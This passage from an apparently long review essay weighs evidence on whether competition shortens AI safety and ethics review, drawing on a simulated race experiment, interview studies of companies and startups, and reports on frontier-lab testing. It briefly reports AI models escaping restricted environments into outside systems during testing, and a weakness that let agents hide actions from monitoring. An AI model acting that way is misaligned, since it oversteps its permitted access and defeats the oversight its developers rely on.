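| Both Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead was associated with more caution among players who had just been cautious, but with slightly more risk-taking among those who had just taken a risk. This difference between the two groups was statistically significant when the rival had played Safe (p = 0.011).

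*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. This follows from the rules, so it need not contradict the title. Both players play the same number of rounds, and only an Unsafe choice gives an extra half step, so whoever has chosen Unsafe more often is ahead during the race and wins at the end. People who like playing Unsafe therefore tend to be in the lead, and this could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. That would fit with the regression, where the effect of position grows after accounting for the first move, a rough sign of a player's inclination. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

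### Earlier contests

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modeled a two-person contest in which one player could have a lead, then tested the model in the laboratory. Their subjects mostly behaved as the model predicted. Risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles are linked in this way, a leader can protect the lead by copying the follower's gamble, so being ahead does not necessarily make a player more cautious.

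Studies of professional sport involve higher stakes, but they observe competitors instead of assigning them positions. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so the researchers could see how much risk each one meant to take. Risk increased from first place to sixth, where lifters announced 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, and then declined. After 17th place it was no different from the leader's. It is very uncertain whether companies behave similarly, but if they do, a close challenger has more reason to gamble than a small developer with no hope of catching up. However, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* looked for extra risk-taking by professional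 teams that were behind and did not find it.

Other researchers varied the amount of competition, which Domingos and Han did not do. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) gave 192 Norwegian students 100 units each per round for 15 rounds and let them bet any amount on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning. The student with the most units in their group at the end of the round won cash, and the others got nothing. Betting nothing was always the best strategy. In a group of four, the other three all lose their bets about half the time, and a student who bet less than each of them then wins.

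Students with one rival bet 18 units on average, and students with three rivals bet 37. When the researchers also announced how many units the last winner had finished with, the average rose to about 51. In one version of that treatment, 93% of students bet something in the first round. Seeing others gamble successfully also misled students, who bet more after a winner had finished with a high total. The researchers doubled the cash prize in the larger groups to keep average earnings equal, so the effect may not come entirely from the number of rivals. Still, this is better evidence that rivalry causes needless risk than anything in the AI race experiment.

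Results from other settings are mixed, so the effect of competition on risk-taking can't simply be carried over from one setting to another. In *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022), Gürtler, Struth and Thon found that professional biathletes took more risk when competition was more intense, measured by the number of competitors and their relative standing. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (2018), Spadoni and colleagues compared contests of two and eight players and found that the effect of adding players depended on how sharply the contest rewarded small differences in performance. In *Do markets encourage risk-seeking behaviour?*, Mengel and Peeters found that interacting in a market made people less willing to take risks.

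### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested AI models in the two-player race. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three models from Google's Gemini Flash family, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%, and the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its behaviour between risk levels, while Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

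People varied far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven recurring patterns and found people in all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model can therefore match the average human rate without showing the range of behavior found in a group of people.

One sentence in the prompt described how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured appetite for risk made practically no difference. A researcher could get almost any result from some of these models by rewording the instructions, so they are poor substitutes for executives.

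It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may well do better.

The 180 races with three, four or five companies used only the two OpenAI models and produced 6,120 decisions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these races cannot show whether more rivals mean more danger, a point on which formal models differ.

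Position in the race affected one model's choices but hardly affected the other's. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal reflects the same problem as in the human data, since models that play Unsafe more often are more likely to be in front.

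### From volunteers to companies

The tendency to match a rival's risk is the finding most likely to carry over to companies, but the volunteers had information that companies lack. After each round, they saw what the rival had chosen, how far it had advanced and how much risk it had built up. An AI developer sees a rival's launch date but rarely knows how much testing came before it, so the developer could cut its own tests to match a shortcut that the rival never took.

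The stakes were tiny, with a prize worth £2 for the winner and a setback costing the player that and a few pence more. Executives can lose a company or a career, which might make them more careful, but they can also win fortunes. The volunteers were not AI specialists, and they made each choice alone within two minutes. Each player also did both of the jobs that a company splits between people who want to launch a product and reviewers who may object, so the results don't show whether competition makes managers overrule a reviewer.

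A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, never anyone outside the race, and losers were immune however recklessly they had played. In the 90% group, a player could even do better by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who did the same would expect about 7 units, while one who played Safe once and then stayed half a step behind would expect about 17. In contrast, a real company that is behind in the race can still be sued if it releases a faulty model. The game resembles ethics review even less, because ethics review deals mostly with harm to outsiders.

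Most importantly, Domingos and Han did not vary the level of competition. Every volunteer had one opponent and competed for the same prize, so we don't know how often they would have chosen Unsafe without one. The two companies also started from the same position and could move equally fast. To compare large and small developers, the experiment would have to make one company slower or poorer from the start.

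## Interviews and surveys in large companies and startups

Unlike volunteers in a simulated race, who decide for themselves how much risk to take, people in companies who notice a problem usually have to convince somebody else. Researchers have been asking them about this experience since about 2019. Most of the studies concern "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, so we can learn much more from them about ethics review than about safety review.

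*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of these mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. People at both large companies and startups make this complaint, but for different reasons. Large companies tend to have reviewers whose advice managers can ignore, while a startup may have no reviewer.

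### How reviewers lose influence in large companies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, focusing on major companies. The interviewees, most of them in the United States, included product managers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and eleven volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs. Companies mostly acted when journalists or regulators pushed them. Several created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already being prepared for release.

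*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks and industry events in 2022. The ethics workers generally found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help but often failed to get their recommendations carried out.

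Most of the reviewers could recommend changes to a product but could not require them, and one former engineer said that vice-presidents had no incentive to back a team that was delaying a launch. The reviewers therefore relied on persuasion. One worked out in advance which members of a product team had the most influence and made sure they attended when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help the team make a better product. Reviewers put most effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so review may have been weakest in the teams that cared least about the problems it was meant to find.

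Launch dates make it harder for ethics teams to persuade product managers. Product managers control a project's time and money, and they often consulted the ethics team only after training the model and shortly before releasing it, when changes cost the most. One interviewee recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." According to Ali and colleagues, executives set these dates to beat investors' expectations with frequent new products. But another ethics worker thought most of the anger about delays would disappear if teams came to him early enough. If he is right, companies could avoid some of the conflict by scheduling reviews earlier, without delaying launches.

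Companies then judge the results by measures that favour the launch. Many have a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users that all teams try to raise. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that its platform caused real-world harm. To get an activity slowed down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to supplying it.

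The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had similar difficulties. They said that short development cycles pushed staff towards goals that were quick and easy to measure, and that performance reviews often ignored responsible AI work. Some tried to justify the work by pointing out that fixing a fault is much cheaper before launch than afterwards, but this argument is weakest for harms that cost the company little.

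Large technology companies often reorganise their teams to keep development fast and flexible, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Reviewers with formal authority could presumably carry on under a new manager, but those who depend on personal relationships have to rebuild their influence. Many product managers may not know that the reviewers exist. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their firm.

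Raising an issue can damage a career. One interviewee said that calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the development process had no place for it. Another, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they took it badly. Interviewees from marginalised groups felt this risk more strongly, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. The person who objects takes most of the risk, while users and perhaps the company benefit, so many faults probably go unreported.

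A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. His point about scale is reasonable. He also said that his company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. However, academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

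Companies can give ethics review real authority. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. They mostly supported this, and others pointed to privacy and security, where companies already had formal checks. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups wanted to go further and let both employees and oversight committees veto AI systems, with nobody able to overrule the veto.

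All these steps could occur in a company without rivals. According to Ali and colleagues, a 2019 article by Metcalf, Moss and boyd attributed the difficulties of "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics, to three habits of thought: faith in technical solutions, in meritocracy and in markets. Only faith in markets has much to do with competition, and even that is a belief about how business should work, which managers may hold whether or not a rival is close behind.

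### What changed by 2025

Volunteers no longer typically do responsible AI work, as they did in 2019. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated responsible AI jobs, in-house fairness tests and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation counts towards performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is the best evidence of a change in attitudes, because interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that the later group was simply more interested in ethics.

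More recent studies support what Ali and colleagues said about deadlines more than they support the picture of lone volunteers. Deng and colleagues cite Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), whose interviewees said that unreasonable time limits had reduced their checks for bias to surface-level ones. Responsible AI teams often still have to work within product teams' timetables and budgets, and they meet resistance from senior managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch.

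Formal review can also grow without gaining influence. Deng and colleagues describe a few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Companies in these fields often required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. A single such recommendation would put an auditor in that 80%, so the figure does not measure how much advice companies ignore.

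Deng and colleagues found that people doing responsible AI work often lack the training for it, a problem that also appears in more than 120 of the studies. Some practitioners apply every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures mean. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, also found that familiarity with ethical principles and with ways of reducing risk varied by role and region. Shallow reviews can therefore result from poor training as well as haste, since more time would not help a reviewer who chose the wrong test.

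The figure of 120 studies counts papers that mention the low priority of responsible AI, whether or not they measured it. Many researchers recruited people who already worked on the subject and might want more support for it. Deng and her co-authors have all published studies of this type, and several of them work at Microsoft. Still, the complaint would be hard to dismiss, because so many separate groups of researchers have heard it.

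### What investors and rivals do to startups

There are far fewer studies of startups. In early work on startup-like environments, Vakkuri and colleagues found through interviews that some software companies disregarded professional ethics, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) gives a more sympathetic account, based on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American startups, mostly in healthcare, business analytics and fitness. The interviews were mainly about outside pressures on how startups build and describe AI, and only partly about ethics.

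The strongest of these pressures came from investors and clients. The entrepreneurs said that most investors and clients could not judge the technology, and that some were not interested in the details. Two entrepreneurs presented the scientific merits of their products to investors, who dismissed the products as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another traced the enthusiasm for AI to junior staff at investment firms, who fear passing up a company that later makes a fortune for someone else. Startups responded to this rivalry among investors by calling everything they did "AI", a term many of the entrepreneurs privately disliked.

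This ignorance affected how startups reported their tests. One entrepreneur said he had to show at least 90% accuracy and would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. Top 3 accuracy counts a result as correct if the right answer is among the model's three best guesses. Suppose a model has the right answer among its best three guesses 86% of the time and among its best five 93% of the time. The company can pass the 90% mark by changing the measure, without improving the model.

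Another entrepreneur gave one of the few accounts in these studies that directly involve competitors. He had included varied data so that his model would work on people unlike those it was trained on. Competitors used more uniform data and reported higher accuracy, and his company lost credibility by comparison. To use invented figures again, a startup that tests its model on patients from ten hospitals might report 88% accuracy, while a rival that uses one hospital reports 95%. The first model may well be safer to use in an eleventh hospital, but a client who compares only the percentages will choose the second, so the startup loses business by testing carefully even if neither company is in a hurry.

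Pressure from investors conflicted with the entrepreneurs' own professional standards. Many valued scientific rigour, and they described careful data selection, scientific advisers and, in one case, independent validation by academics. Winecoff and Watkins conclude that these founders often kept up their standards internally while adopting the exaggerated language that outsiders expected. If so, investor pressure distorts a startup's claims about its model sooner than it distorts the testing. However, the evidence for careful testing comes from the founders, who have an obvious reason to describe their work as careful.

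Several founders avoided venture capital because they worried that investors would impose timetables designed for ordinary software, although AI also needs expensive data labelling and continuous monitoring. Some raised money through crowdfunding, which left them with more control. One founder, who had also refused requests from clients, looked for investors who shared the company's values and would accept some lost revenue. Another said that investors were so keen on AI that "they find you". Competition among investors gives founders more freedom to refuse bad terms, so it could make careful work easier.

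Regulation had mixed effects. The entrepreneurs generally approved of privacy laws, and some thought that good privacy practices gave them an advantage over slower rivals. One company put off meeting stricter rules by staying out of markets such as the European Union, but its founder did not expect that to work for long. Entrepreneurs in healthcare were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States. They found the process expensive and unpredictable, and some looked for grey areas or loopholes. One company dropped AI products that its founder believed could save lives and chose something more profitable, partly because approval was difficult.

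A compulsory outside review can thus make a small company safer, drive it out of a market or encourage it to hide from the reviewer. Whether the review is worthwhile depends partly on how good it is, which the entrepreneurs disagreed about. One thought the FDA's standard for her product was higher than any human could meet, while another thought the data requirements were fairly low and objected mainly to the cost. He also said that customers trusted the FDA's approval more than they trusted statistics. Passing a review that customers recognise can therefore help a startup with no reputation compete.

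### What small companies can afford

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) reports interviews with 17 people at organisations outside the largest technology companies. Twelve worked at startups, and the rest included people at two listed companies, a city government and a venture capital firm. The poorest organisations generally had fewer than 15 employees. Hopkins and Booth found that individual staff at smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions than staff at large companies, but less money and less developed methods for checking bias.

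A lack of money can weaken testing even when nobody overrules a reviewer, as the case of a pet care software startup shows. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different faults, so large companies often train several versions, compare them and release the best. The startup's director of engineering said that it could not afford to train more than one. Of the organisations in the study, only the one most like a large technology company used this method. The others may have been just as careful, but they had no other versions to compare their models with.

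Two language-learning startups faced competition from Google. Their users expected translations at least as good as Google Translate's, which neither startup could match, and paying to use Google's system was too expensive. Both responded by limiting what their products would do, rather than releasing features that worked poorly. They did this partly to reduce risk, even though it may have driven users away. Releasing such features would have been just as understandable, and two companies are far too few to show which response is more common.

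Startups also depend on models that other people trained. Many of the entrepreneurs Winecoff and Watkins interviewed used transfer learning, which means adapting a model that a university or large company has already trained, using a smaller dataset. This saves money, but the startup may know little about how the original developer chose the data or what faults it found. An interviewee at a small property company told Hopkins and Booth that Amazon's tools were good products but largely a "black box", which made it harder to audit and debug the company's own software.

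The larger developer can miss problems too. Deng and colleagues note that companies that build general-purpose models may have no access to data about real users, while the companies that have this data may not understand the model's design. Each can review its own work properly and still miss a fault that appears only when a particular group of people uses a particular model. A startup benefits from any checks the original developer made, but it cannot always repeat them or find out what they left out.

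### What ethical policies cost

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed AI startups and found that 58% had adopted a set of AI principles. Startups were more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology companies or had been affected by privacy rules. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), by the same researchers, found that some startups had dropped training data or turned down business to keep to their policies. Startups with policies were also more likely to seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data.

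Giving up training data or turning down a client is a meaningful sacrifice for a small company, since data and early customers may be most of what it has. Such sacrifices are better evidence that ethics affects a startup's decisions than its published principles are. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, which found no evidence that a professional code of ethics influenced their decisions in moral dilemmas. A startup can easily publish principles that have just as little effect. But the startup survey cannot show that policies caused the sacrifices, because founders who care about ethics are probably more likely both to write a policy and to turn down a dubious client.

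According to *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024), the researchers approached 4,593 startups, mainly in Europe and the United States, and aimed their questions at founders, chief executives and chief technology officers. They received 376 responses (8%), of which 59% reported ethical principles. If founders who were proud of their principles were more willing to answer, the true share is lower. For example, if startups with principles were twice as likely to respond as those without, only about 42% of the startups approached would have had them.

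Bessen and colleagues suggest that the costs of sharing data and following ethical policies may create a trade-off between more competition in AI products and more ethical production. Ethical requirements can therefore reduce competition, whereas the usual worry about races is that competition makes developers less careful. A strict requirement that a large company can easily afford could put a small one out of business. A regulator who wanted both careful startups and a competitive market might need to make review cheaper as well as compulsory.

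### Large companies and startups compared by cause

Deng and colleagues conclude from six studies that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI. In one of these, from 2021, Crockett and colleagues found that people in small businesses and startups knew it was important to check their models for bias, but had little room to do so while struggling to survive. This fits what Hopkins and Booth heard. An engineer at a startup may be able to change the product after one conversation with the founder, but may never have a free week to look for problems. In a large company, a specialist may find a problem and then spend months looking for someone who will agree to fix it.

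The same remedy would therefore not help both large companies and startups. A rule that managers must answer a reviewer's objections could make a real difference in a large company. More money would not necessarily help there, because the company can hire reviewers and still ignore them. In a startup with ten employees and no reviewer, the rule would achieve almost nothing, but a cheap, well-designed test or an outside specialist might help a good deal.

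Investors can press both large companies and startups to move faster, but they have more direct power over startups. A large company that disappoints investors may see its share price fall, while a startup that fails to raise its next round of funding may have to close. The founder of a startup can also be the person who raises the money, decides the launch date and judges whether the product is safe. Interviewers can learn about disagreements at large companies because ethics workers there complain that product managers overrule them. If a founder privately decides to skip a check, there may be no disagreement to report.

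Customers can strengthen review in both large companies and startups. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and by Schor and colleagues (2024), in which work on explainable AI won support inside organisations once customers visibly demanded it. A large customer probably has more influence over a startup, which may not survive without the contract. The link between data-sharing and ethical principles in the startup survey is consistent with this, although large technology companies might instead choose partners that already have principles. Customers can also weaken review by asking for the wrong thing, as with the founder who needed a figure beginning with 9.

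### How much of this is competition

None of the interview studies described here measured competition separately from other causes of haste. Interviewees talk about deadlines, revenue and investors far more than about rivals. Deng and colleagues attribute the shortage of resources to the profit-driven and fast-paced nature of the industry, but that pace may have causes other than rivals. Frimpong's framework for ethics suppression does list competitive intensity, alongside public scrutiny and regulatory pressure. To separate competition from other causes, interviewers could ask for specific occasions when a rival's launch changed the date or scope of a review, then check the answers against company records. They could also visit the same company before and after a rival's launch, much as Vaast returned to the same practitioners.

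The people who agree to talk may be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could make companies look worse than they are if people with a grievance are keener to talk, or better if people in the most secretive companies are unable to. Several companies turned down Hopkins and Booth, saying they did not do machine learning. The researchers often heard this from organisations whose own marketing advertised machine learning.

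The comparison between large companies and startups is weaker still, because researchers interviewed different kinds of people. At large companies they mostly interviewed employees whose job was to find ethical problems, and at startups they mostly interviewed founders and senior managers. Ethics workers are better placed to notice a manager ignoring a warning than founders are to notice themselves doing it. This could explain part of why large companies appear obstructive and startups appear well-meaning but short of money. Interviewing junior engineers at startups and product managers at large companies would make the comparison fairer.

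Researchers have also rarely watched reviews take place. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues examined, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people and questions them as they work, and two used controlled experiments. Most studies included Americans, but only nine included anyone from Asia, so we know very little about how Chinese developers handle the same pressures.

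The largest gap in this research concerns frontier labs. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and note that most existing studies deal with older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. A frontier lab may have specialist safety teams, as large companies have ethics teams, and may also depend on its next round of investment, as startups do. We can't tell from interviews at other companies whether a frontier lab's reviewers have more influence than the ethics workers interviewed, because a dangerous model threatens the lab itself, or less, because a month's delay costs so much more.

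## Records of how long models were tested and when releases were held back

The ethics workers and founders in these interviews often complained about deadlines but rarely said how long a review had lasted. The developers' own publications and leaks to newspapers indicate roughly how long reviews lasted for a few frontier models.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days to assess new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work, who described less thorough tests with less time and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted o3, which OpenAI was about to release, with GPT-4, which had six months of testing. City AM's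 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a current tester who thought this was a time for more caution, not less. All three articles retell the *Financial Times* report, so their agreement does not make it more certain.

OpenAI wrote in its o1 series system card that outside red-teamers had access to the models from early August to mid-September 2024. According to the company's announcements, it determined on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, after further tests.

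| Model | Period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | All testing before release |
| o1 series (2024) | About six weeks | Outside red-teamers' access to successive versions |
| o3 (2025) | Days | The time testers say they had |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 25 days | From the first warning about hacking to the confirmed result |

These periods cover different things, so they do not form a trend. The Astra figure leaves out any tests before 7 August, and the o1 figure leaves out all testing by OpenAI's own staff.

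The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account links shorter testing to competition more directly than most of the interviews do. But testers do not normally set launch dates, so they may have been guessing at the executives' reasons.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

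### Whether days and months measure the same work

OpenAI's reply could be correct. In a hypothetical case, a team might spend 22 weeks designing a set of tests and four weeks running them. If the next model needs the same tests and software can run them in four days, the review time falls from six months to less than a week, though both models get the same scrutiny.

Reusing old tests saves a company less time when a new model can do much that its predecessor couldn't, because the tests have to suit the new model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an existing test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Automation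 had presumably made the first test quick to run, but OpenAI still had to design the second one and find the specialists.

The most serious claim in the *Financial Times* report was that OpenAI had run one kind of misuse test only on older and less capable models. In this test, testers fine-tune a copy of a model, which means training it further on specialised material such as biology papers, to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. They need custom data and outside experts for this. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini described how a fine-tuned GPT-4o had solved one biological task but gave no such result for any newer model. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

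OpenAI's decision to skip tests that required fine-tuning its newer models is stronger evidence of weaker review than its shorter testing schedule, because better tools can explain faster tests but not skipped ones. It does not show that competition was the cause, since fine-tuning is expensive and OpenAI may have thought it could judge the newer models without it.

Testers also objected to working on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outside testers of the o1 series had also received versions from different stages of training. Testing checkpoints gives testers more time, but engineers may introduce a fault after the tests. It also makes the length of a review ambiguous, since a tester can have access to a model for six weeks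 but to the version customers will use for only a few days.

Outside reviewers sometimes find weaknesses that a company's own tests missed. In a 2026 pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, found a weakness that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every such weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

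In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, promising them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators' reports could eventually provide a better record of testing than leaks do. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies had given less than the full employee-like access they had promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, competition limits what outside reviewers can see even when they have plenty of time.

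### What insiders say one company cannot do alone

During testing and training in 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of outside organisations, in some cases after breaking out of a restricted environment. In late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the best-known case, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with comments from signatories.

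The employees worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast to control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

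Complaints about haste usually come from reviewers, but some of the people who signed this letter help set the pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. This is good evidence that senior people feel the pressure, but blaming competition is also convenient for executives because it spares them from defending their own company's schedule.

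The signatories were a small minority of staff at each company. By one count on 28 July, they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The staff totals came from LinkedIn. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never heard of the letter.

Some signatories explained how they thought the pressure worked. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. His colleague Micah Carroll feared that efforts to prevent harm would not keep up if more dangerous models arrived every couple of weeks. The obvious remedy is for rivals to agree to slow down together, but Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentioned that doing so may break antitrust law.

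Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that models were strong enough by 2026.

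Amodei's plan shows what he believed one company could do by itself. The only step he took alone in September was to commit Anthropic immediately to admitting outside evaluators and giving them the kind of access that employees have. He left slowing down to the stages that depended on others. Common limits on the rate of progress would require companies in democratic countries to act together, and some forms of cooperation would need government help because of legal obstacles. Worldwide limits would require agreements with authoritarian states.

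In November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described a related problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that they complained OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The volunteers in the simulated AI race, by contrast, knew this about their opponents.

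OpenAI decided to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. Rivals could use the figures to judge how fast OpenAI was progressing, but not how much care it was taking. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* noted that Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

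They also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei has long said that it can even improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published in November, he explained how this "race to the top" works when companies compete for staff. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

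Amodei gave no examples with names or dates, and he has an obvious interest in the story because it justifies building powerful models at a company founded out of concern about them. Mowshowitz liked the idea but objected that candidates may cite a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. Still, fear of losing staff is a form of competitive pressure, and it can favour longer reviews as well as shorter ones.

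### Objections to slowing down

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals on behalf of smaller companies. He argued that rules for frontier laboratories would let companies with large legal teams write the law and shut out newcomers. He also thought Amodei worried a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

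Le Pogam's objection matters most for a small developer that hopes to train one of the most advanced models, since rules that cover only those models would never apply to many startups. The danger to such a developer is real, but legislators could address it by making reviews cheaper without making them shorter.

Other critics of the employee letter suspected that the companies wanted higher profits, or saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny. The letter offers some grounds for the second fear, since controls strong enough to hold back every developer in the world would be powerful if a bad government held them. But the employees asked only for the means to slow down, and left open who would decide to use them.

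Even Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei was so confident that Anthropic would notice in time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the employees because he thought their letter played down the danger. He also doubted that security measures would achieve anything once AI systems were improving themselves. On that view, a longer review has little value unless the reviewers are prepared to stop the project permanently.

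### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The employees had said companies were under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI did so within weeks, and Anthropic followed in the autumn.

| What the company stopped | How long | Trigger | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some later-stage training of models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Security incident | Smaller training runs and tests |
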